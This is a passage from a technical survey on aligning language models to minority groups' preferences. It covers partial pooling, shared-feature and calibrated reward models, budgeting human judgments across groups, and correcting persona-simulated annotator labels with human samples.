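This compromise is called partial pooling. On a question that splits evenly, $n$ independent judgments give a $v$ of $4/n$. The table uses a $\tau$ of 0.3, which corresponds to a gap of about 7 percentage points. The last three columns show the typical error in log-odds.

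| Independent judgments | Weight on the group's own estimate | Error, group's data only | Error, pooled estimate | Error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 44 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 85 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 500 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

In an earlier example, 10 people made 500 comparisons, which carried about as much information as 85 independent judgments. A developer who counted all 500 as independent would give the group's own estimate a weight of 0.92 instead of 0.66, and would therefore trust it too much.

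The developer also has to estimate $\tau$, usually by subtracting the sampling noise from the observed spread between groups. Suppose the estimates for eight groups have a variance of 0.14, of which noise accounts for 0.05, leaving 0.09 for $\tau^2$. With only eight groups, the 0.14 has a standard error of about 0.075. Lowering or raising it by that much would change the weight for 85 judgments to 0.24 or 0.78, respectively.

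For a single question, partial pooling does the same thing as an intermediate group weight. Its advantage appears in a full reward model, where each group can have its own reward:

$$r_g(x,y) = r_0(x,y) + \phi(x,y)^\top\delta_g$$

Here $r_0$ is the common reward, $\phi$ is the list of features and $\delta_g$ contains the group's differences. The developer fits everything at once by minimizing

$$\sum_i \ell_i + \frac{1}{2\tau^2}\sum_g \lVert\delta_g\rVert^2$$

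where $\tau$ is now the expected size of a difference in one coefficient. At $\tau = 0$ every group gets the common reward, and a very large $\tau$ gives separate models. In between, the majority's comparisons can teach the model that people like correct answers, while the minority's comparisons change only the coefficients on which they provide enough evidence. A group weight can't do this, because it moves a single reward that everyone shares.

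### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

Survey statisticians use partial pooling to estimate opinion in groups too small to survey well. Multilevel regression with post-stratification has two steps. The first fits a model in which each cell's log-odds are a sum of partially pooled effects:

$$\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = b + a_{\text{age}(c)} + a_{\text{education}(c)} + a_{\text{region}(c)}$$

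The second step averages the predictions for the cells that make up the target, using the number of people $N_c$ that a census reports for each:

$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_c N_c\,\hat p_c}{\sum_c N_c}$$

In the raking example, 20 of the 100 annotators over 65 had no degree, while 75% of people over 65 in the population have none. Suppose 70% of older people without a degree and 50% of those with one prefer the first response. The plain average over the older annotators would be 54%. Raking on separate totals would raise it to 58%, and weighting the two education groups by their census shares would give the correct 65%.

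That 65% relies heavily on 20 people. The multilevel model makes the estimate less noisy by also using the preferences of younger people without a degree, and it can predict for a cell with no annotators. The prediction will be wrong if age and education interact in an unusual way that adding their separate effects misses. The method also needs the full census table, and like raking, it can't correct for people who never joined the pool.

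### A few shared features

Differences between groups might be large but involve only a few traits, such as a taste for brevity or for caution. *SharedRep-RLHF*, by Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, builds this assumption into the reward:

$$r_g(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^\top B\,a_g$$

All groups share the matrix $B$, and each of its $K$ columns defines a reward. The mixing weights $a_g$ are nonnegative and add up to 1, so each group's reward is a weighted average of those $K$ rewards. With 4,096 features and 20 groups, separate models would need 81,920 coefficients. With $K = 4$, the shared matrix needs 16,384, and each group adds only three free weights.

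The method fits $B$ and all the mixing weights together on everyone's comparisons. It then trains the language model to raise the lowest group's reward, as MaxMin-RLHF does, but subtracts a penalty for responses whose reward is uncertain.

The researchers state that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error for every group satisfies

$$\lVert \hat B\hat a_g - B^* a_g^*\rVert_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 N} + \lambda B_{\max}^2}$$

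where $B_{\max}$ limits the length of each column of $B$. The bound has the same form as the one by Zhu and colleagues for a single group, but $N$ counts everyone's comparisons. If it were correct, more data from the majority would be enough to make the minority's reward accurate.

The bound can't be correct for every group. If one group supplied no comparisons, its mixing weights would not appear in the loss, so the fit could give them any values, however much data came from other groups. The problem seems to be a step in the proof that treats one group's error as if it applied to every group's comparisons. Keeping the errors separate would bound only the average squared error, weighted by each group's share of the data. A group with 5% of the data could have a squared error 20 times as large as that average, so its error would still depend on how many comparisons it supplied. The version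 of *SharedRep-RLHF* published at AAAI 2026 states the same bound.

The experiments simulated every group by scoring responses with fixed formulas. For film reviews, the majority's formula rewarded short text, while the minority's was 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity. For math explanations, correctness made up 20% of both groups' scores. The other 80% was brevity for the majority and detailed, step-by-step reasoning for the minority. The next table compares the method with MaxMin-RLHF, which learns a separate reward for each group. The win rate is the percentage of a model's responses that scored higher on the minority's formula than those of a model trained on the true rewards.

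| Task | Minority's share of the data | Change in the minority's average score | Win rate, MaxMin-RLHF | Win rate, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1% | +0.097 | 21.4 | 25.3 |
| Film reviews | 5% | +0.062 | 25.2 | 26.0 |
| Film reviews | 10% | +0.059 | 28.3 | 31.8 |
| Film reviews | 20% | +0.052 | 24.0 | 31.5 |
| Math | 1% | +0.071 | 19.9 | 29.7 |
| Math | 5% | +0.151 | 4.9 | 25.3 |
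| Math | 10% | +0.099 | 11.4 | 28.9 |
| Math | 15% | −0.040 | 30.5 | 24.9 |
| Math | 20% | −0.026 | 31.7 | 22.8 |

Sharing helped most where the minority had little data, as the theory of borrowing predicts. But the method's own math score fell from 0.310 to 0.270 as the minority's share rose from 1% to 20%, when more minority data should have raised it. In a third task, on chat responses, the win rate rose by only 1 or 2 points.

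The number of coefficients can't explain the gains. There were only two groups, and $K$ was 2 for reviews and chat and 16 for math, so $B$ had enough columns to hold each group's separate reward in its own column. A linear model with shared features can therefore represent any pair of separate rewards, and it would fit the data exactly as well as two separate models if fully trained on the same features. The improvement may come from stopping earlier, when both groups' data have shaped the shared layer but the groups' rewards haven't fully separated. A better test of the method would use many groups and a small $K$.

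### What the group still has to supply

Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, derived a bound that separates the two sources of error. They studied linear regression in which many tasks share $r$ combinations of $d$ features. If earlier tasks supply $n_1$ examples and a new task supplies $n_2$, the squared prediction error on the new task is, apart from constants and logarithms, at most

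$$\frac{d r^2}{n_1} + \frac{r}{n_2}$$

The first term is the error from learning the shared features, which data from all the tasks reduce. The second is the error from learning how the new task combines those features, which only the new task's data reduce. A model trained on the new task alone would have an error of about $d/n_2$.

With 100 features, three shared combinations, 9,500 examples from others and 500 from the group, the two terms are 0.095 and 0.006, compared with 0.2 when using the group's data alone. Ten times as much data from others would reduce the first term to 0.0095 but leave the second unchanged. With 4,096 features, the first term would be 3.9, larger than the signal, so 9,500 examples would be far too few to learn the shared features.

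The same division holds for preferences. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave each person a reward built from $k$ shared features. They bounded the gap between the trained model and the best model for that person. One term in the bound shrinks as the total number of comparisons from everyone grows, and another shrinks only as the number from that person, $N_p$, grows. They also proved that, in the worst case, no method can make the gap smaller than a constant times $\sqrt{k/N_p}$. If we treat a group as one such person, the number of comparisons from that group limits accuracy in the same way.

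Sharing can still greatly reduce the data a group needs. The earlier approximation for the error in a reward gap, $2\sqrt{d/n}$, gives 0.89 for 100 coefficients and 500 comparisons. If the shared features were already known and the group needed only three weights, the error would be about 0.15. For someone new, Park and colleagues keep the learned features fixed and fit only that person's weights. They also propose sorting people into clusters and fitting one model per cluster, since using more clusters reduces bias but increases noise.

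Related methods use the same idea under other names. Reward factorization writes a person's reward as a weighted sum of a few base rewards. Group Preference Optimization trains a small transformer on data from many groups to predict a new group's preferences from a few examples.

### When the texts differ but the preferences don't

Some groups differ from the annotators mainly in how they write. Wu and Choudhury (2025) present a method for such cases, DIAL, in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*. It trains a reward model using labeled comparisons from a source, such as English posts, and only unlabeled text from the target.

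The model has two outputs. One is trained on the source comparisons to predict rewards. The other, called the critic, is trained to measure the distance between the model's internal representations of source and target texts, and training changes those representations to shrink the distance. If the critic can't distinguish the two sets of texts, the reward learned on the source should also work on the target. The researchers prove that the error on the target is at most the error on the source plus a multiple of the distance.

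One test measured transfer from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese on posts from three Reddit forums. Average accuracy over the nine combinations of language and forum was 62% for a model trained only on English comparisons and 66% for DIAL. Training on labels in the target language also gave 66%. On a safety dataset, training on 10 labeled comparisons gave 84.5% accuracy, and adding 130,000 unlabeled examples through DIAL raised it to 92%.

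The proof assumes that the source and target share one true reward. The language test guaranteed this because the researchers machine-translated the English posts and kept the original labels, so it couldn't show whether Korean speakers prefer different answers. If older users both write differently and want different things, DIAL will apply the younger annotators' preferences to older users' texts. The unlabeled data wouldn't reveal this mistake, so the developer needs at least a small labeled test set from the target group.

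### Several rewards without group labels

When nobody recorded group membership, a developer can still learn from how often people disagree. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward with a small set of rewards $r_j$ that have weights $\alpha_j$. For a pair $u$, let $p^*(u)$ be the share of people who prefer the first response, and $\hat p(u)$ the total weight of the rewards that rank it higher. The set is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if

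$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[(\hat p(u) - p^*(u))^2\big] \le \varepsilon$$

If 30% of people prefer a blunt answer, the rewards that score it higher should have about 30% of the weight. The developer trains a language model on each reward. The developer can then show users several answers, let them choose a model, or pick one at random according to the weights.

The number of rewards needed is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, however many people there are. We can see why by drawing $k$ people at random and using their true rewards. The share of the sample that prefers a given response has a variance of at most $1/(4k)$, so some set of 25 people has an average squared error of 0.01 or less.

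This guarantee is weak for a minority. With 25 random people, there is a 28% chance that none belongs to a group that makes up 5% of the population. Calibration might not reveal the omission, because a set that matches everyone else perfectly and ignores the group is off by at most 5 percentage points on any pair, a squared error of at most 0.0025.

Even perfect calibration doesn't recover the real groups. Suppose half of the population likes short, formal answers and the other half likes long, casual ones. People would split evenly on separate questions about length and formality, just as they would if half liked short, casual answers and half liked long, formal ones. The learned rewards could therefore describe combinations of tastes that nobody has.

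Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set of rewards is computationally hard in general, so they add rewards one at a time, training each on the errors that remain. They trained eight rewards on each of four datasets. Several annotators had judged every pair in each dataset, and in one dataset the annotators were simulated. Two to four rewards were enough to beat the best possible single reward, and the gains tapered off at about six.

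The comparison treats the single reward as a strict ranking that predicts 100% or 0% on every pair. A Bradley-Terry reward predicts probabilities, so the limit doesn't apply to it, and it might match the shares on its own. The benefit of the set is that it provides separate models with different tastes.

A developer with a few hundred comparisons from a named group could test each of the eight rewards on those comparisons and use the one that fits best. Choosing among eight rewards requires much less data than fitting thousands of coefficients, though possibly none of them will suit the group. The method also needs several judgments of each pair, so Community Alignment would be a better source than PRISM.

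### Answers in proportion to the population

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) aims for a language model that gives each group's favorite response roughly in proportion to the group's share of the population. It defines a group as everyone with the same first choice, so group membership depends on the question.

Pairwise comparisons don't show how many people rank a response first, but they do limit the number. If only 5% of people prefer the curry to the pork, at most 5% can have curry as their favorite. The limit for response $y_i$ is its worst result against any other response:

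$$m_i = \min_{j \ne i} P(y_i \succ y_j), \qquad \pi(y_i) = \frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}$$

The second formula sets how often the model gives each response. This frequency is at least the group's true share divided by $\sum_j m_j$. In the earlier dinner example, 5% of people rank the dishes curry, rice, toast, pork, and 95% rank them pork, rice, toast, curry.

| Response | Share who rank it first | Limit $m_i$ | How often the model recommends it |
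|---|---|---|---|
| Hot curry | 5% | 0.05 | 4.8% |
| Pork chops | 95% | 0.95 | 90.5% |
| Plain rice | 0% | 0.05 | 4.8% |
| Dry toast | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Curry now gets nearly its fair share of recommendations, whereas a model with standard training would always recommend pork. But the recommendations don't depend on who is asking, so a member of the small group still gets pork, that group's last choice, nine times out of ten, while some members of the large group get a curry they can't stand. The guarantee covers how often a view appears across all users, and it doesn't ensure that the answers suit a particular minority.

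Representing groups in exact proportion to their size is impossible from comparisons alone, because different populations can produce the same pairwise results. Kim and colleagues measure how often a method chooses each group's favorite, divided by the group's share of the population, and score the method by its worst-represented group. With 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, their method scored 0.49 and standard RLHF scored 0. But its choices were less popular overall. People preferred them to a random film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF's choices.

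The gains were smaller for a tuned 3-billion-parameter language model. On questions about favorite colors, the method scored 0.09 and DPO scored 0. On general instructions with simulated groups, the method scored 0.14 compared with DPO's 0.13 when the groups differed in expertise, and 0.50 compared with 0.38 when they differed in preferred style.

### Groups unlike the rest

Borrowing relies on some resemblance between groups, so it pulls the estimate for an unusual group toward everyone else's. In the running example, 80% of the small group and 20% of other people prefer the first response. With 85 independent judgments from the group and a $\tau$ of 0.3, partial pooling estimates the group's share at 53%. With 10 judgments the estimate is 26%, and the model ranks the group's preferred response second.

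Shared features can fail more completely when none of the earlier tasks depends on a feature that the new task needs. Tripuraneni and colleagues point out that the earlier data then contain no information about that feature. For example, a reward built from the majority's tastes may have no feature for whether a recipe is halal, and no choice of mixing weights can add one.

Removing outliers has a similar effect on sets of rewards. Halpern and colleagues show how to drop rewards that disagree with the population much more than the best one does, with a limited loss of calibration. They intend this to exclude extreme views, but the rule can't distinguish extreme views from a minority's ordinary views. If a 5% minority and the majority are each unanimous and disagree on some pairs, the minority's reward disagrees with a randomly chosen person 19 times as often as the majority's does, so it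 is an obvious candidate for removal.

The risk is smaller when people within every group also disagree. In MultiPref, one of the four datasets, an average of 63% of annotators agreed on a pair. Any reward must conflict with between about 37% and 63% of judgments there, so a rule that drops rewards with at least twice the lowest conflict rate would remove nothing.

A developer who expects a large difference on certain topics, such as fasting for a religious group, can give those topics their own $\tau$. With a $\tau$ of 1.4, the same 85 judgments would give an estimate of 78%, close to the true 80%. But all 85 would have to be about fasting, and a general preference dataset may contain only one or two such judgments.

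## Collecting new judgments and using simulated ones

A developer who needs 85 judgments about fasting usually has to collect them, because weighting cannot create judgments that the group never made. It is cheaper to have a language model imitate the group's annotators, but the developer then needs to check its answers against real judgments from the group.

### What new judgments buy

If a dataset has 500 minority comparisons among 10,000, collecting 500 more from the minority would double the group's data and cut the standard error of its estimated preferences by 29%. Getting those 500 by sampling from the same pool would take another 10,000 comparisons, since only one in 20 comes from the minority. Targeted collection is therefore cheaper unless each minority comparison costs more than 20 times as much as an ordinary one.

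New comparisons also add more information when they come from new people. In the earlier example, 10 people's 500 comparisons were worth about 85 independent judgments, and another 500 from the same people hardly helped. Collecting those additional 500 from 50 new people instead, 10 each, would raise the total to about 350, if the developer weights each person's data by its precision.

New people cost money to find, however. If recruiting one person costs as much as $c$ comparisons, and $\rho$ is the correlation between one person's judgments, the best number of comparisons per person is

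$$m^* = \sqrt{c\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

With $c = 10$ and $\rho = 0.1$, this is about 9.5. A budget equal to the cost of 1,000 comparisons would then pay for 50 people making 10 comparisons each, which is equivalent to 263 independent judgments. Spending the same budget on about 17 people making 50 each would give the equivalent of only 141.

### Dividing a budget between groups

When one model must serve everyone, the developer has to decide how many comparisons to collect from each group. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, approximate the error for group $g$ as

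$$R_g \approx \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g^{a}} + \frac{\tau_g^2}{n^{b}} + \delta_g$$

The first term shrinks with the group's own data, the second shrinks with everyone's, and the third remains however much data there is. With a fixed total $n$, only the first term depends on how the developer divides the budget. The average error over the target is lowest when one more example would reduce it equally in every group, which gives

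$$n_g \propto \big(q_g\,\sigma_g^2\big)^{1/(1+a)}$$

If $a = 1$ and the groups are equally hard to learn, a group that makes up 5% of the population should supply 19% of the data. A developer with 500 minority and 9,500 majority comparisons should therefore collect new ones only from the minority until there are about 2,200 minority comparisons. This is best even if the developer cares only about the population's average error, because extra comparisons reduce error most in groups that have few.

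In practice the best share is probably lower. When Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets, the exponent $a$ ranged from about 0.02 to 0.54. The minority's best share is 12% when $a$ is 0.5 and 8% when it is 0.2. The formula also assumes that how judgments are divided between groups affects only how precisely the model learns. If groups disagree and share a single reward, the division also changes whose preferences the reward fits, so the developer needs weights to restore the target shares.

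Dividing the data well between groups reduces the need for weighting. If the target is half-and-half, 5,000 comparisons from each group need no weights and have an effective sample size of 10,000, compared with 1,900 when only 500 of the 10,000 come from the minority. In experiments by Rolf and colleagues, weighting helped most when a group had very little data, but it helped less than a better division did. On a set of book reviews, weighting made predictions worse.

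The same researchers tested whether a pilot sample could guide later collection. They fitted the error curves to 2,500 reviews from each of two genres, then chose the split of new reviews that should minimize the worse genre's error. Over ten trials, this split produced a lower worst-genre error on average than splitting the reviews equally or by population share. But for 20,000 new reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 14% across trials. A pilot with a few hundred comparisons would be even less reliable.

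*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) tuned four language models toward 13 demographic groups, and some groups gained more than others even though the budgets were matched. The developer has to decide how much such differences matter. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) makes that decision explicit by allocating human feedback according to stated welfare priorities.

### Choosing what to ask

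Standard methods for choosing comparisons favor pairs that are nearly tied. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), for instance, selects pairs with nearly equal rewards for people to judge, since these are the most ambiguous. This isn't enough to find disagreement between groups, because an even split in the pooled data can mean either that everyone is indifferent or that the groups want opposite things. The developer needs a separate prediction for each group, or at least a list of topics on which the groups are likely to differ.

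Pairs that divide the groups are much more informative about the difference between them. When choices are evenly split, a 5-point gap is twice its standard error with about 800 independent judgments per group, while a 20-point gap requires only 50. However, pairs chosen for disagreement will exaggerate how much the groups differ overall, so the developer should keep a random sample of pairs to measure the typical gap.

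Liu and colleagues describe designs that choose comparisons, and sometimes annotators too, to estimate the reward's coefficients as precisely as possible. In the earlier example, a group had 490 comparisons about length and 10 about formality. Adding 100 about length would lower the standard error of the length coefficient only from 0.09 to 0.08, while adding 100 about formality would lower the standard error of the formality coefficient from 0.63 to 0.19.

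Tests with several groups have found modest benefits from choosing pairs adaptively. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) measured the worst-off group's distortion, a ratio that is 1 when the chosen responses are as good as possible. It was 1.080 with adaptive choice and 1.091 without it in a study of coffee ratings, and 1.070 and 1.099 in one of text completions. The adaptive and non-adaptive procedures also scaled their scores differently, so the choice of pairs may not account for the whole gain.

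Changing the responses can matter more. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models toward particular values. Models trained on PRISM's original responses beat the untuned models only about half the time, while those trained on deliberately varied responses beat them roughly 70–90% of the time. A language model supplied the preferences and judged the results, so the experiment shows how much the choice of responses matters, but not how well the models would suit real people. For Community Alignment, the researchers used three varied responses and one ordinary response in the first turn of each conversation.

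The groups should also judge the same material, which is why Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts to annotators at random. A developer can still cover a group's interests by adding its members' prompts to a common pool, then randomly assigning prompts from that pool to annotators from every group.

Comparing groups on individual questions takes many people. Ten judgments from a group on one pair of responses give a standard error of 16 percentage points, so a developer with a small budget can usually measure disagreement only across a whole topic.

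### Language models as annotators

A developer can ask a language model to answer as a member of the group, for example as a 70-year-old woman without a degree. This method, called persona prompting, can produce thousands of judgments for little money, but recent tests have found that they often match real people's judgments poorly.

Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, gave Llama 2 13B the profiles of people who had labeled hateful tweets and abusive conversations. On the tweets, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.35 among the six human annotators and between 0.55 and 0.81 among the simulated ones. On the conversations, seven of the eight humans most resembled the same persona, and six of the eight personas matched no one. Llama 2 is an old model, so current models may not make the same errors.

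Newer models still have this problem. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, had 15 models predict how groups answered questions in three large surveys. Adding a group's description to the prompt did not consistently improve the predictions. They then fitted a regression from the models' predicted shares to the real ones, which improved the match by 16.3% on average. One to ten survey distributions were often enough to fit it.

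That improvement may have little to do with differences between groups. On one of the surveys, the World Values Survey, the match after correction was exactly 80.3 out of 100 for nine of the 15 main combinations of model and method without group descriptions. The regression probably gave those models' output little or no weight and predicted much the same answer for everyone. The match also got worse for some groups. The average rose from 69.7 to 81.1 for Central Africa but fell from 86.2 to 84.1 for Northern Europe.

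Training on survey data can help more with predictions about individuals. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) simulated people's daily energy intake. The average error was 1,257 kilocalories with demographics alone, 1,418 with more detailed personas and 815 after fine-tuning on related survey data. Even among women of similar age and weight with the same ethnicity and diet type, real intake ranged from 500 to 2,500 kilocalories, so no model could predict each woman's intake from those traits.

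### Correcting simulated labels with human ones

*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) concludes that uncorrected synthetic responses can't support claims about a population. Prediction-powered inference corrects them with a small human sample. Suppose a simulated group prefers the first response in 72% of 10,000 pairs. On a random 200 of those pairs, real members prefer it 58% of the time and simulated members 70%. The simulation is 12 points too high on those 200 pairs, so subtracting 12 points from 72% gives a corrected estimate of 60%.

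More generally, let $z_i$ be a human label and $f_i$ the simulated label for the same pair. With $n$ human labels and $N$ further simulated ones, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(z_i - \lambda f_i\big)$$

If the human labels are a random sample, the simulation's bias cancels for any fixed $\lambda$, including the $\lambda = 1$ used in the example. With unlimited simulated labels, the variance is $\mathrm{Var}(z - \lambda f)/n$, which is smallest when $\lambda$ is the slope from regressing human labels on simulated ones. The minimum is $\sigma^2(1-r^2)/n$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two kinds of label. Human labels alone would need a sample $1/(1-r^2)$ times as large to reach the same variance.

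| Agreement with individual human choices | Correlation | What 500 human judgments are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 0.24 | 531 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 667 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1,389 |

The table assumes that both kinds of label split evenly. A correlation of 0.5 is equivalent to having a third more human data, and a correlation of 0.8 to having about 2.8 times as much human data. If the developer fixed $\lambda$ at 1 instead, the method would gain nothing at a correlation of 0.5 and do harm at lower correlations.

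Real preference data are probably nearer the top row. The reward models that Oh and colleagues tuned to individual countries matched about 62% of PRISM participants' choices. Disagreement within a group also limits the gain. If 70% of a group prefer one response in every pair, even a simulation that reproduced those shares exactly would correlate at only 0.4 with individual choices, a gain equivalent to 19% more data.

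*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes how researchers use this kind of calculation to choose a mix of human and simulated participants for a given budget. No standard number of human labels suffices. According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), the number needed depends on the subgroup, the overlap and how much the outcome varies, among other things.

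### Correcting the training loss

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same correction to DPO. If $\hat z$ is the AI's label and $z$ the human's, the corrected loss is

$$L = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell_j(\hat z_j) - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big[\ell_i(\hat z_i) - \ell_i(z_i)\big]$$

The second sum estimates how much the AI's labels distort the loss. Its weights $w_i$ correct for differences between the responses that humans judged and those that the AI judged.

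The researchers reversed 40% of the labels in a chat dataset at random, then restored the human labels for a fifth of the pairs. At a low sampling temperature, ordinary DPO on the mixed labels produced a model that beat the dataset's preferred responses 55.3% of the time. The corrected version reached 67.1%, close to the 68.0% achieved with human labels for every pair. When a small language model supplied the faulty labels and labels from a larger one replaced the human labels, ordinary DPO reached 72.3%, the corrected version 79.1%, and training on only the larger model's labels 83.7%.

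However, Xia and colleagues did not train DPO on the human-labeled fifth alone, so the results don't show how much the AI labels added. A group's simulated labels would also have systematic errors, which are harder to correct than random reversals. The corrected loss can also be unstable, because wherever the human and the AI disagree, the bracketed difference reduces to the reward gap, and a large network could lower the loss without limit by widening that gap. To prevent this, training has to stop early or penalize large gaps.

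### Sending human labels where the model errs

Human labels are most useful where the simulation is unreliable. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model on AI labels and sends human annotators the pairs where the model's predictions differ from those labels. This performed as well as full human annotation with 6–7% of the human effort. But the aim was to learn one overall preference. If the AI consistently labels pairs as the majority would, the reward model's predictions will match those labels, and the pairs that a minority would label differently will never be sent to human annotators.

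Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, instead predict errors by group. They used 1,000 human ratings of how polite emails were and 1,000 of how offensive Reddit comments were, and had GPT-5.2 rate the same texts. Their method had a budget of 200 human ratings per trial:

1. Reveal some human ratings at random and measure the model's squared error on each.
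2. Train a predictor of that error from the annotator's demographics.
3. Reveal further ratings in batches, with a higher chance for annotators whose ratings the model is likely to get wrong, and update the predictor after each batch.
4. Correct the model's average for each group, weighting each human rating by the inverse of its chance of selection.

The table shows the average error in percentage points over 20 trials, measured against each group's average in the full data.

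| Method | Politeness, aged 50+ | Politeness, all age groups | Offensiveness, aged 50+ | Offensiveness, all age groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompts only | 12.9 | 7.0 | 28.4 | 19.7 |
| Correction, human ratings chosen at random | 13.6 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Correction, human ratings directed by predicted error | 11.2 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 6.0 |

For offensiveness, correction removed most of the error no matter how the researchers chose the human ratings. Directing the ratings helped the oldest group slightly but raised the average error on both tasks. For people aged 18 to 34, the error on offensiveness rose from 2.4 to 7.3 points. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to help poorly modeled groups rather than as a general improvement.

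The redirection was also small. The number of ratings from the oldest group rose from about 9 to 12 of the 200 for politeness and from 22 to 26 for offensiveness. For offensiveness, the number from Black annotators fell from 9 to 7. The predictor can't distinguish a group whose judgments the model has learned poorly from one whose members disagree with each other, so it may direct ratings toward disagreement that more data won't remove. A developer who already knows the target group would do better to set a quota for it.

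If past surveys include both human and simulated answers, the developer may not need the initial random ratings. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) uses such records to predict which new questions will have the most error left after correction, and assigns human labels accordingly.

### Simulated minorities and stereotypes

The main objection to simulating a minority is that the model may repeat stereotypes about it. Mehrotra and colleagues warn that persona prompts can misrepresent groups and exaggerate their differences, and advise against using them in place of human input. Sarumi's simulated annotators showed unusually high agreement, which suggests that a simulated group may also have less internal disagreement than the real one.

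Prediction-powered inference corrects a stereotype's effect on the estimate of a group's average. If the simulation overstates older people's preference for formal answers by 20 points, the error can be estimated from a random sample of older people's real choices and subtracted. A worse stereotype usually lowers the correlation between simulated and real choices, which reduces the gain in precision but doesn't bias the result.

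The correction doesn't make the individual simulated answers accurate. If the simulation is 20 points too high on religious questions and 20 points too low on an equal number of others, the average correction is zero and both errors remain. Correcting each topic separately requires human labels on each topic. If a developer trains the reward model on the simulated labels without the corrected loss, the model will learn the stereotype, even if the developer has corrected the group's reported average.

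The correction also doesn't account for people who never joined the pool, because the human sample represents only those who did. When developers direct human labels toward poorly modeled groups, members of those groups have to do more of the work. Mehrotra and colleagues recommend telling annotators about this burden and paying them accordingly.
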